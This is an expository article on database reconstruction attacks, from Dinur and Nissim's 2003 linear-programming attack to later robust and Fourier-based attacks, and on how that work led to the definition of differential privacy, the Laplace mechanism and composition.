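The attack closely resembles decoding a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds redundancy so that the receiver can recover the message even if the line corrupts part of it. The rule for adding redundancy is called an *error-correcting code*. In the simplest code, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote.

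In the attack, the message is the database, and its encoded form is the list of exact answers to all the queries. With 10,000 patients, the 10,000 bits become 1.77 million counts. The system's errors are the noise on the line, and the attacker is the receiver. A good code keeps the encoded forms of different messages far enough apart that noise can't turn one into another. The disqualifying lemma provides this separation. If two databases differ on many patients, their exact answers to at least one query differ by more than 2E, so no noisy list can fit both.

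The engineer wants a message that can be decoded, whereas the hospital needs to publish accurate counts that nobody can decode. But almost any large set of random counting queries is a good code, and linear programming makes the decoding fast.

In this attack every count may be slightly wrong, whereas a standard error-correcting code has to cope with a few symbols that are completely wrong. Some proofs from 2007 onward allow some answers to be wildly wrong as well, and others need fewer queries. The attacker also recovers only a database close to the true one. Exact recovery is impossible once E reaches one half, because the system can then hide any single patient's bit by answering with midpoints.

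### Running the attack

The 2003 attack runs in polynomial time, but it can still be very slow in the worst case. Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (2008), put its worst-case running time at about n⁵(log n)⁴ steps. For 10,000 patients, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ steps, which would take 100 million years at a billion steps per second. For 100 patients, it would take about five hours. However, linear programs are usually much easier than the worst case. Cohen and Nissim, in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2019), tested the attack on simulated query systems with databases of about this size and solved each linear program in less than four seconds on a personal laptop.

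Their simulations also showed that E is difficult to choose in practice. They used bell-curve noise, which has no maximum, so the attacker has to pick a bound and hope that nearly all of the errors fall within it. For 100 people and noise with a standard deviation of 4, a bound of 2.5 standard deviations was too tight. Half of the runs with 1,850 queries had no solution, and neither did at least 90% of those with 2,250 or more. With a bound of three standard deviations, all 240 runs with at least 2,550 queries had a solution, although four or five errors in each set of 2,550 should have exceeded the bound. The true database breaks some of the inequalities in such a run, but a slightly different list of fractions can still satisfy them all. Looser bounds always gave a solution but made the guesses less accurate, because more wrong candidates satisfied the inequalities.

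An attacker can avoid choosing E by looking for the numbers that fit the answers best overall. OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project, publishes a notebook called *Reconstruction* that does this with *least squares* instead of the linear program. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared differences between the candidate's counts and the answers. The notebook still uses random queries and rounding at one half.

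Its data come from a US Census Bureau survey and describe 100 people. The attacker knows 13 facts about each person, including age, sex, education and marital status, and wants to learn who is a US citizen. Since the attacker can't name people, the notebook forms random groups from the known facts. It multiplies each fact by a random whole number below 691, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 691. People with an odd remainder are in the group. New multipliers give a new group that looks random, and anyone who knows the 13 facts can work out who is in it.

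The attacker asks 200 such queries. With exact answers, the notebook recovers the citizenship of all 100 people. When the system adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2, it gets 95 people right. A newer run in OpenDP's *Reconstruction Attack* got 88 right, and the difference comes from the random draws. Guessing that nobody is a citizen gets 60 right. When the noise's standard deviation exceeds 10, which is √n here, the attack does worse than that guess.

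The notebook also tests rounding, and the attacker surprisingly does better when the rounding is coarser. The attacker gets 55 people right when each count is rounded to the nearest 20, but 73 (82 in the newer run) when it is rounded to the nearest 40, which allows errors twice as large. The average count is about 20, so rounding to the nearest 20 turns almost every answer into 20, much as the useless database always answers with half the group's size. Rounding to the nearest 40 gives 0 for about half of the queries and 40 for the rest, so each answer reveals whether the true count was above or below 20. The attacker therefore still does far better than guessing, even though the errors can be as large as 20, twice √n.

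## From the attack to the definition of differential privacy, 2003 to 2006

Besides its attacks, the 2003 paper shows that random noise of about √T is enough to protect each patient's secret bit if an attacker can make only T queries. When T is much smaller than n, this noise is well below √n, so a hospital can publish useful totals. The proof also introduced the quantity that differential privacy limits. Dinur and Nissim worked out this result with Cynthia Dwork, as Dwork and Nissim note in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004).

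### Noise against a limited attacker

To prove that a system protects privacy, Dinur and Nissim had to define privacy, and they did so with a game. A coin flip sets each patient's bit, for n bits in all. The attacker asks up to T queries, names one patient, sees every other patient's bit, and has to guess the missing one. The system is private if no attacker can guess right with a probability much above one half. Few real attackers would know n − 1 of the bits, but a system that withstands such an attacker also withstands anyone who knows less.

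For each query, the system flips R fair coins, subtracts R/2 from the number of heads and adds the result to the true count. This noise has a variance of R/4 and therefore a standard deviation of √R/2. (Dwork and Nissim's paper prints √R, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

Suppose R is 10,000, so the standard deviation of the noise is 50. The attacker asks how many people are ill in a group that includes Mr X, and 300 of the other members are ill. The true count is 301 if Mr X is ill and 300 if he isn't. An answer of 350 means the noise was 49 if he is ill and 50 if he isn't. Noise of 49 is about 2% more likely than noise of 50, so even odds that Mr X is ill become 1.02 to 1. An answer of 250 would lower the odds by about the same proportion.

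The proof tracks the logarithm of this ratio, the probability of the answer if the bit is 1 divided by its probability if the bit is 0. Ratios multiply from one answer to the next, so their logarithms add. If each of 100 answers raised the odds by 2%, the attacker would be about 88% sure that Mr X is ill. But the noise pushes some answers up and others down, so the total behaves like a *random walk*, in which steps in opposite directions mostly cancel. After 100 queries, the typical size of the total is about 0.2, which makes the attacker only about 55% sure. A slight drift toward the truth adds only about 0.02 over the 100 queries.

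In general, T answers move the logarithm by about √T divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so the standard deviation has to grow in proportion to √T. The theorem multiplies it by further logarithmic factors to make large movements extremely unlikely.

For a hospital with a million patients, half of them ill, ordinary sampling error would be about 500, ten times this noise. The advantage disappears as T approaches n, when the noise reaches about √n, which matches the square-root threshold of the linear programming attack.

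### Prior knowledge and larger records

A real hospital record contains more than one bit, and a patient's chance of having a given disease usually isn't 50%. To handle the first problem, Dwork and Nissim in 2004 allowed queries about any yes-or-no property of a whole record, such as "smokes and has heart disease". To handle the second, they let the attacker start with a different belief about each patient, provided that the records are independent.

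Dwork and Nissim measured privacy by the change in the attacker's *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the attacker gives to some fact about a patient. After T queries, the log-odds must almost certainly have changed by no more than a fixed amount, even if the attacker knows every other record. This is stricter than limiting the change in p. If an attacker's belief that a patient has a rare disease rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, p changes by less than 0.001, but the odds grow about a thousandfold.

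The paper also showed that the noise still allows research across separate databases. For example, one database might record who smokes and another who has heart disease. An analyst draws random groups until one contains noticeably more smokers than expected, then queries the other database for the number of people in that group with heart disease. If smokers are more likely to have heart disease, the count will tend to be high.

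For example, suppose an analyst draws random groups of 500,000 people from a population in which a fifth smoke, and 15% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have heart disease. A group with 300 more smokers than average should have 30 more heart patients. The number of heart patients normally varies by about 180 between groups, so the analyst has to repeat the test many times. But noise of 50 is too small to hide the 300 extra smokers, and it adds little to the normal variation in heart patients.

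In *Practical Privacy* (2005), Blum, Dwork and colleagues extended the method from yes-or-no properties to any value between 0 and 1, and used noise drawn from a normal distribution. They called the approach SuLQ, for "sub-linear queries", because the number of queries must stay below the number of records. They mainly studied what an analyst could compute from noisy sums alone.

One of their examples is *k-means*, a standard way of sorting records into clusters. The usual program assigns each patient to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its patients and repeats. Revealing a patient's nearest centre would breach that patient's privacy, but the analyst doesn't need to know it. The analyst sends the current centres, and the system returns a noisy count of each cluster's members and noisy sums of their measurements. Dividing the sums by the count gives the new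 centres. With five clusters and ten measurements per patient, each round takes 55 queries. Blum and colleagues did the same for several other methods, including decision trees and principal component analysis. None of these needed its own privacy proof, because each used the data only through the noisy sums.

Near the end of the paper, Blum and colleagues removed a weakness of bell-curve noise. With that noise, the further an answer lies from the true count, the more it reveals about a single bit, without limit. Such extreme answers are rare but possible, so the earlier proofs had to allow for a small chance of a serious leak. Blum and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution whose density falls by the same factor for each unit of distance from zero. A change of 1 in the true count then changes the probability of any answer by at most that factor, however extreme the answer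 is. However, the noise must grow in proportion to T instead of √T, because the proof now assumes that every answer could shift the attacker's beliefs in the same direction.

### The 2006 definition

The definitions up to this point described the attacker's beliefs. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), compared two databases directly. Call two databases *neighbours* if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every pair of neighbours d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

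Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

The same holds with d and d′ exchanged, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. In the 2003 proof, the bits were random and this same ratio stayed small with high probability over T queries. The definition sets a fixed limit on the ratio for every output and every pair of neighbours, with no assumptions about where the data came from or what the attacker knows. At ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%.

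Dwork and colleagues called this property "ε-indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", which Dwork first used in another paper that year.

The definition rules out noise that is always even. If Mr X's bit changes the true count from 512 to 513, an answer of −87 goes from impossible to possible, so the ratio of its probabilities is infinite and the system fails for every ε. The definition also rules out every deterministic procedure, including fixed rounding, except one that always gives the same output. If the output ever changes, it must change between some pair of neighbours, and the ratio for that pair is again infinite.

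A looser version, *(ε, δ)-differential privacy*, adds a small allowance:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The looser definition permits bell-curve noise, for which the probability ratio exceeds e^ε only for rare answers. But δ must be far below 1/n. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients picks one at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing Mr X's record affects the output only if the hospital picks him, a 1 in 10,000 chance. So the hospital satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it always exposes one patient.

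### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

The 2006 paper also extended the method from sums to almost any numerical question. The *sensitivity* of a question is the most that one person's record can change its true answer. It depends only on the question, not on the data. A count has a sensitivity of 1, and a sum of salaries that each fall between zero and $200,000 has a sensitivity of $200,000.

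The *Laplace mechanism* adds noise from the distribution that Blum and colleagues had used, the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is

(1/(2λ)) × e^(−|y|/λ).

The scale λ is the sensitivity divided by ε, and the standard deviation is √2 × λ. For one counting query at ε = 1, λ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The answer is within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time, whether the database holds 100 patients or a million.

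Suppose 40 other patients in the group are ill, so the true count is 41 if Mr X is ill and 40 if he isn't. The system answers 43. The density of that answer is e^(−2)/2, or about 0.068, if he is ill, and e^(−3)/2, or about 0.025, if he isn't. The ratio is e, or about 2.7. An answer of 60 gives the same ratio, since it is also one unit further from 40 than from 41. An answer of 38 gives 1/e, and an answer between 40 and 41 gives a ratio between 1/e and e. So the answer can multiply or divide the odds that Mr X is ill by at most 2.7. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance can reach at most 73%, and one who thought there was a 1% chance can reach at most 2.7%.

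The general proof follows the same steps. Changing one record moves the true answer by at most the sensitivity, so its distance from any output changes by at most that much. Dividing this change by λ leaves at most ε in the exponent.

The gain over the earlier papers is largest for questions with many parts. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with each of 100 main diagnoses, and each patient has exactly one. Changing one patient's diagnosis lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity of the whole table is 2, regardless of how many diagnoses it lists. At ε = 1, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Treating the table as 100 separate queries would require a standard deviation of about 141.

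### How privacy loss adds up

The figure 141 comes from *composition*, the rule for combining releases. If one release is ε₁-differentially private and another, with its own independent noise, is ε₂-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The probability of seeing a particular pair of answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Changing one record changes these two probabilities by factors of at most e^(ε₁) and e^(ε₂), so it changes their product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The argument also holds if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

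A data holder can therefore set a total, often called a *privacy budget*, and stop answering when the queries have used it up. A budget of ε = 1 split equally over 100 counting queries gives each query 0.01, so λ is 100 and the standard deviation is about 141.

Composition also applies when data holders don't coordinate. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the example of two hospitals with some patients in common. If each runs an ε-differentially private analysis, the combined results are 2ε-differentially private, even for people whose records are in both databases. They note that many other natural definitions of privacy lack this property.

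Further computation on a released output does not increase the privacy loss. An attacker can run a linear program on the answers, or combine them with a newspaper or a leaked staff list, and the limit on the effect of any one record still holds. Groups have weaker protection, because changing the records of c people can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(cε).

Basic composition is enough to stop the linear programming attack on 10,000 patients, but it requires so much noise that the answers would be useless. With a total ε of 1 across all 1.77 million queries, the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 million. Later methods answer large sets of queries far more accurately.

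### Why the guarantee is relative

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can achieve this goal. Differential privacy doesn't promise that nobody will learn anything about a particular person.

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is treated as a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little from this alone, but can use the published average to calculate her exact height. Terry Gross need not be in the database, and the average may be an ordinary statistic.

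The general proof, joint work with Moni Naor, uses the published answers as an encryption key. Suppose the last digit of a published count is 7, which nobody could have predicted, and a person's secret is the digit 3. Somebody who knows both digits adds them, keeps the last digit of the sum and gives the attacker the hint "0". The hint is worthless alone, since every secret digit is equally likely to have produced it. An attacker who looks up the count subtracts 7 and recovers the 3. Noise doesn't prevent this, because there are methods for extracting the same key from two slightly different versions of the answers. The proof assumes a helper who knows the secret and the data, which is rather contrived, but the height example shows that a harmful hint can be ordinary.

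A database is useful only if it tells people something they didn't know, and someone might combine any such fact with what they already know to learn something private about a person. Dwork therefore proposed a relative guarantee. A harmful disclosure may still occur, but it must be almost as likely if the person's record isn't in the database. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, her choice to take part can't change her chances of being covered by much.

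In Dwork's paper, two databases are neighbours if one has an additional record, whereas in the original version of *Calibrating Noise* they are neighbours if one record has different contents. This matters when comparing values of ε, because changing a record amounts to removing it and adding another. A system that is ε-differentially private under Dwork's definition may therefore be only 2ε-differentially private under the other.

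### The limit on guessing bits

With neighbours that differ in one person's bit, the definition gives a simple limit on reconstruction. Suppose coin flips set all n bits, and the attacker sees the output of an ε-differentially private system. As in the 2003 game, we can also show the attacker every bit except Mr X's. Before the release, the odds that his bit is 1 are even. Afterwards, they equal the probability of the output if his bit is 1, divided by its probability if his bit is 0. The two databases are neighbours, so the odds are between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Whichever value looks more likely, its probability is at most

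e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This is about 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1. An attacker who doesn't know the other bits can't do better by any method.

For 10,000 patients, the attacker gets at most about 7,311 bits right on average at ε = 1, and 5,250 at ε = 0.1. The limit applies to each bit even when the attacker knows all the others. At ε = 1, the chance of a very high score is therefore no greater than if each guess independently had a 73% chance of being right, and the chance of getting at least 90% of the bits right is below 10^(−380).

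No general proof could lower the 73% bound, because one differentially private method reaches it. In *randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, each person reports the true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise. An attacker who copies the reports gets that share of the bits right on average, which is 73% when ε = 1. The altered disc in Dinur and Nissim's appendix, on which each bit is flipped with probability one quarter, uses the same method with ε = log 3, or about 1.1.

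The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. The last column of the table is for an attacker who starts out thinking a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | Highest chance of guessing a coin-flip bit | Highest probability after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
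| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Above ε = 2.2, the definition no longer rules out an attacker who recovers 90% of random bits. At ε = 10, it rules out almost nothing. Because privacy losses add up, a data holder who allows ε = 1 for each of ten releases guarantees only ε = 10 overall. A system with a large ε can still be much safer than the table suggests, since the table shows only what the definition guarantees by itself. For example, one noisy count at ε = 5 can't reveal 10,000 bits, though it might reveal Mr X's bit to somebody who already knows the other 9,999.

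The calculation also assumes that the bits are independent. Suppose Mr X lives with nine relatives, and an infection always spreads to all ten of them or none. Their bits are then the same, so the attacker can learn about Mr X's bit from the combined effect of ten records. At ε = 0.1 for each person, the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing his bit correctly rises from 52% to 73%.

### Whether the attack led to the definition

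The papers of the time support a less direct connection between reconstruction attacks and differential privacy than *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* claims. It says that the discovery of these attacks "directly led to the definition of differential privacy".

Differential privacy grew out of Dinur and Nissim's work. *Calibrating Noise* (2006) describes itself at the start of its abstract as continuing research they initiated, and Nissim is an author of all four papers from 2003 to 2006 that developed the noisy-answer method. Dwork and colleagues explain that the new definition came from the earlier proofs. The earlier papers had defined privacy by what an attacker could learn, but had proved it by comparing the probabilities of the answers under different data. Using that comparison as the definition was a simplification. The mathematical form of differential privacy therefore comes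 more from the 2003 paper's result on limited attackers than from its attacks.

The definition also drew on work that Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Ramakrishnan Srikant presented at the same 2003 conference as Dinur and Nissim. They had set a worst-case limit on how much an attacker's beliefs could change when people randomise their data before handing it over. Dwork and Nissim describe this work as concurrent with and independent of Dinur and Nissim's. Dwork and colleagues wrote that their basic definition was the same one, adapted to systems that answer queries.

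Dwork herself gave a different motive, the proof that Dalenius's goal is unattainable. In the acknowledgements of *Differential Privacy*, she wrote that "differential privacy was motivated by this result". *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor's full account of the proof, repeats the point in its abstract. Dwork also credits Nissim with introducing her to the subject of systems that answer queries, and says that conversations with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started her group's interest in privacy.

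The prizes don't settle how much the 2003 paper contributed to differential privacy. It won a test-of-time award in June 2013 from PODS, the conference where it first appeared, but the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's notice, *Kobbi Nissim wins the ACM PODS Alberto O. Mendelzon Test-of-Time Award 2013* (2013), doesn't mention differential privacy. The Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, went to *Calibrating Noise* alone, and EATCS's *2017 Gödel Prize* (2017) doesn't mention what inspired that paper. Harvard SEAS's *Dwork awarded Gödel Prize* credits *Calibrating Noise* with introducing differential privacy.

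The best support among the awards comes from the 2022 announcement of the Paris Kanellakis Award, which honoured Dinur and the researchers who wrote the later papers. The citation, quoted in Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP's *Differential Privacy* (2022), puts the 2003 theorem first and says that the papers of 2004, 2005 and 2006 "further defined and studied" differential privacy. This makes the theorem part of the foundations, but the order of the work isn't evidence of what anyone was thinking at the time.

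Because of the theorem, a data holder must limit accuracy or the number of queries, whichever definition of privacy they prefer. But many rules would prevent reconstruction, including the half-sample, which protects nobody in the half it keeps. The decision to compare neighbouring databases, and to do so by ratios, therefore did not follow from the theorem.

Dwork and colleagues had a good argument for limiting the ratio between two probabilities. Cryptographers more often limit the difference and require it to be negligible, but that can't work for statistics. Any database of 10,000 records can be turned into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time, in at most 10,000 steps. If each step changed the probabilities by much less than 1 in 10,000, the output would be nearly the same for all databases, and researchers would learn almost nothing from it. A limit on differences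 loose enough to be useful would also allow a hospital to publish one random patient's record. A limit on ratios rules this out and still allows an accurate count.

Even so, the stricter rule didn't entirely replace the old ones. The definitions of 2003 to 2005 allowed a large loss of privacy with a very small probability, as does (ε, δ)-differential privacy, now the most widely used variant.

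## Stronger attacks from 2007 onward

The efficient 2003 attack depends on conditions that a hospital might try to break. Every answer must be fairly accurate, so the hospital could include some wildly inaccurate answers. An attack on 10,000 patients takes 1.77 million queries, so the hospital could stop answering before then. The attack uses queries about arbitrary groups of patients, so the hospital could publish only ordinary tables. Later attacks weaken all of these defences, though some of the proofs need extra assumptions.

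### Wildly wrong answers

A single wildly wrong answer makes the error bound E huge and the 2003 theorem useless. It also makes the attack fail. Suppose the hospital answers almost every query to within 3 but reports 9,000 ill patients in a group of 5,000. No candidate database fits that answer, so the linear program has no solution. A more plausible false answer could rule out the true database while keeping incorrect ones as candidates.

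Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, replaced the strict inequalities with a score, the sum of the distances between a candidate's counts and the system's answers. The attacker can still use a linear program to find the candidate with the smallest score, again allowing fractions, and then rounds it as before.

Minimizing the sum of the distances, instead of the sum of their squares, makes the attack nearly immune to outliers. Suppose five answers to the same question are 40, 41, 40, 41 and 900. Least squares gives their average, about 212. The number with the smallest total distance is the median, 41, and it would still be 41 if the last answer were nine million. Raising the estimate from 41 to 42 brings it 1 closer to the outlier, however far away that is, but 1 further from each of the other four answers.

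The same reasoning shows how many wild answers the attack can tolerate. If all the other answers are exact, the true database is at distance 0 from each of them, and a wrong candidate's distance is the gap between its count and the true count. On a wild query, the candidate may be closer to the answer than the true database is, but by no more than the gap between their counts. The attack can therefore choose the candidate over the true database only if the wild queries account for at least half of the total gap over all queries.

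A data holder who wants the attacker to pick this candidate should falsify the answers with the largest gaps. In the main version of the attack, each query multiplies every patient's bit by a random weight from a bell curve and adds up the results, so the gaps also follow a bell curve. The 23.9% of draws furthest from zero, those beyond about 1.18 standard deviations, make up half of the total distance from zero. If fewer than 23.9% of the answers are wild, the attacker almost certainly won't pick the candidate. Dwork and colleagues extended this result to all candidates at once, using a number of queries proportional to n. If the remaining answers are off by up to E, the number of wrong bits is at most a constant times E².

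A data holder who has seen the queries and falsifies more than 23.9% of the answers can make this attack return any database they like. Earlier experiments by Donoho and by Candès and colleagues had succeeded with 30% to 35% of the values corrupted, probably because the errors didn't depend on the queries. If the data holder must choose which answers to falsify before seeing the queries, the attack works for any share below half. If the wild errors are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, it works for any fixed share below 100%. A hospital that relies on independent symmetric noise therefore needs errors of about √n or more on almost every answer.

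Few databases accept weights drawn from a bell curve, but the attack also works with weights of +1 and −1. An attacker can build such a query from ordinary counts by doubling the count for a group and subtracting the count for everyone. With these weights, the attack may get a few extra bits wrong even when the good answers are exact, because the gaps for a candidate with only a few mistakes don't follow a bell curve.

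An attacker with unlimited computing time can succeed even if just under half of the answers are wildly wrong. If two databases each fit more than half of the answers, some answers must fit both, and on those queries the two databases have nearly equal counts. Random queries seldom give nearly equal counts for databases that differ on many patients.

No attack can guarantee reconstruction when half of the answers can be arbitrarily wrong. As Dwork and Yekhanin point out, a system could answer half of the queries from the true database and the other half from a copy with every bit flipped, and an attacker couldn't tell which was real. But the attacker could still narrow the possibilities to those two, and knowing one patient's diagnosis would then reveal all the others. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a quarter of the answers are accurate, for instance, exhaustive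 search gives at most four candidates, one of which is close to the true database.

### Fewer questions

Dwork and Yekhanin found an attack that needs only about n queries, all of which the attacker can choose without any randomness. A database of four patients, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, is enough to show how it works. Suppose everyone except patient 01 is ill. The attacker asks for four counts:

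- all four patients, which gives 3;
- patients 00 and 10, which gives 2;
- patients 00 and 01, which gives 1;
- patients 00 and 11, which gives 2.

The attacker doubles each of the last three counts and subtracts the total of 3, which gives 1, −1 and 1. Each result is the number of ill patients in a pair minus the number outside it. Patient 00 is in every pair, so the attacker adds all three differences to the total, gets 4, and divides by the number of patients, which is also 4. The result is 1, so patient 00 is ill. For patient 01, the attacker reverses the sign of the differences for the two pairs that leave this patient out. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so patient 01 is healthy.

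With n patients, the labels are longer, and there is one query for each label. Each query's group contains the patients whose labels share an even number of 1s with the query's label. The calculation is a Fourier transform, which can be computed very quickly.

If every count is within E of the truth, each difference is within 3E. By Parseval's identity, the squared errors in the patients' estimated bits then add up to at most 9E² over the whole database. A bit is wrong only if its estimate is off by at least one half, which adds at least one quarter to that sum. So at most 36E² bits are wrong, and this bound holds with certainty.

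The number of patients has to be a power of two, but an attacker can add imaginary healthy patients until it is. For 10,000 patients, the attack takes 16,384 queries and about 230,000 additions and subtractions, which is a negligible amount of work for a computer. If E is 3, the attacker gets at most 324 bits wrong.

Even this attack guarantees nothing about any patient until the attacker has asked roughly n queries. Dwork and Yekhanin's second attack targets one patient at a time, with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the size of the database. In each query, the attacker assigns every patient a whole-number weight from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and asks for the total weight of the ill patients.

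To learn whether Mr X is ill, the attacker could give him a weight of (p − 1)/2 and everyone else 0. But the answer to this direct question might be one of the wild ones. The attacker instead works around it:

1. Pick two random lists of weights, u and v. Let q be the list of weights in the direct question.
2. For each t from 1 to p − 1, ask the query with weights q + tu + t²v, replacing each weight by its remainder after division by p.
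3. Find a quadratic curve in t that passes close to more than half of the answers, again working with remainders.
4. Read off the curve's value at t = 0, which is close to the true answer to the direct question.

Each query looks random on its own, so the data holder cannot tell which ones matter. The fitted curve is reliable because any two quadratics that each fit more than half of the answers can differ only by a small constant.

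Suppose a hospital releases a table from which anyone can work out answers to weighted queries, and 75% of those answers are within 5 of the truth. With p = 331, an attacker needs 330 queries and about 12 billion steps, and has at least a 75% chance of learning Mr X's bit. These figures are the same whether the hospital has a thousand patients or a billion. The attacker can be more certain of the result by repeating the attack with new random lists and taking a majority vote.

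The attack requires the good answers to be accurate relative to the weights. In this example, one patient can change a true answer by as much as 330, yet most answers must be within 5 of the truth. Even a system that flipped Mr X's bit and answered everything else exactly would break this assumption, because most queries give him a weight above 5. Dwork and Yekhanin call the requirement "the weakest aspect of our result". The attack therefore shows the danger of very accurate answers to weighted questions, but it doesn't apply to ordinary counts with errors of 5.

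In all of these attacks, the attacker can fix the questions in advance. Filmus and colleagues studied what an attacker gains by adapting the questions to earlier answers, when the secret is a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Once the attacker's error is near the smallest achievable, each batch of well-chosen questions roughly squares the excess over that minimum, so an excess of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and then 0.00000001. But adapting the questions doesn't lower the minimum.

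### Reconstruction from ordinary tables

Statistics offices publish cross-tabulations, which count the people with each combination of a few attributes, but not counts for random-looking groups like those in OpenDP's notebook. In 2010, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues showed in *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables* that cross-tabulations can be enough for reconstruction.

Suppose each patient has 50 yes-or-no attributes that the attacker knows, and the hospital publishes every table that crosses three of them with the disease. Each cell answers a counting query about a group, such as how many smokers over 60 who live alone have the disease. There are 19,600 ways to choose three attributes from 50, so for 10,000 patients the tables give more equations than unknown bits. The attacker finds the least-squares solution and rounds each value at one half.

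Unlike the groups in the earlier proofs, these groups aren't independent. Smokers over 60 who live alone overlap heavily with smokers over 60 who are retired. Most of the work in the 2010 paper is proving that this overlap weakens the attack only slightly if the known attributes are themselves random. With A known attributes and r of them in each table, the attack recovers nearly all the bits when n is small enough compared with Aʳ and the errors are somewhat below √n. For larger databases, the errors must be somewhat below √(Aʳ), and the theorem guarantees recovery of only about Aʳ bits. With a million patients and the same 50 attributes, √(Aʳ) is about 354, while √n is 1,000.

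The allowed error is far below √n. For tables with three known attributes, the theorem divides √n by the thirteenth power of log n. With 10,000 patients, the allowed error is far smaller than one person, so the theorem describes how the threshold grows but doesn't guarantee that an attack would work on a real hospital. Unlike coin flips, real attributes can also be closely linked, as age and retirement are, and the more closely they are linked, the less new information each table adds.

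### Which sets of queries allow reconstruction

These attacks work because no two very different databases give similar answers to all the queries. There are two standard ways to measure this property.

One treats the queries as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each of the k queries and a column for each patient. The grid turns any list of n numbers into k sums. Taking the length of a list to be the square root of the sum of its squares, the *smallest singular value* σ is the smallest factor by which the grid can multiply a list's length. Ullman (2017), in *Reconstruction Attacks*, gives the resulting bound. An attacker who solves the equations and rounds gets at most

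4kE²/σ²

bits wrong. The k errors form a list of length at most E√k, solving the equations multiplies that length by at most 1/σ, and each wrong bit adds at least one quarter to the squared length of the result. For a very large number of random groups, σ² is close to k/4, so the limit is about 16E². With E = 3, that is 144 patients.

If σ is zero, some change to the list of numbers leaves every answer the same. Repeating a query can't fix this, because it adds no new equation. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated averages of continuous measurements protected by bell-curve noise. Further releases reveal new aspects of the data only if they cover different people or measure something different about them. Repeating an average can even hurt the attacker if the releases share a fixed privacy budget. Under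 basic composition, splitting the budget over 100 copies multiplies the variance of the noise by more than 10,000, but averaging the copies divides it by only 100. With tighter accounting, the two effects cancel.

The other measure, which Muthukrishnan and Nikolov connected to privacy in 2012, is *discrepancy*. The version needed here comes from *Differentially Private All-Pairs Shortest Path Distances* (2022). Each patient gets a mark of +1, −1 or 0, and at least a fixed share of patients, such as a tenth, must get +1 or −1. A marking's score is the largest total, ignoring sign, of the marks in any query's group. The discrepancy is the lowest score any such marking can have. The +1s and −1s correspond to a candidate's false ones and false zeros, so each total is the gap between the candidate's answer to a query and the true one. If the discrepancy is above 2E, an exhaustive search rules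 out every candidate that is wrong about at least a tenth of the patients.

More random queries raise the discrepancy, but slowly. According to Ullman, the error that exhaustive search can tolerate with k queries grows like √(n log(k/n)), so going from 10n queries to 1,000n raises the tolerable error by only about 70%.

A data holder can easily compute singular values, but discrepancy is harder to compute. *The Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2012) shows that even estimating a related quantity, hereditary discrepancy, to within a factor of 3/2 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But the paper gives a fast method for a rougher estimate.

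Some common queries, such as histograms, fail both tests. A histogram divides patients into separate groups, such as 100 districts with 100 patients each, and counts the ill patients in each. A candidate with the right number of ill patients in every district fits all the answers exactly, even if it lists the wrong people as ill. Marking one patient in a district +1, another in the same district −1 and everyone else 0 makes every district's total zero.

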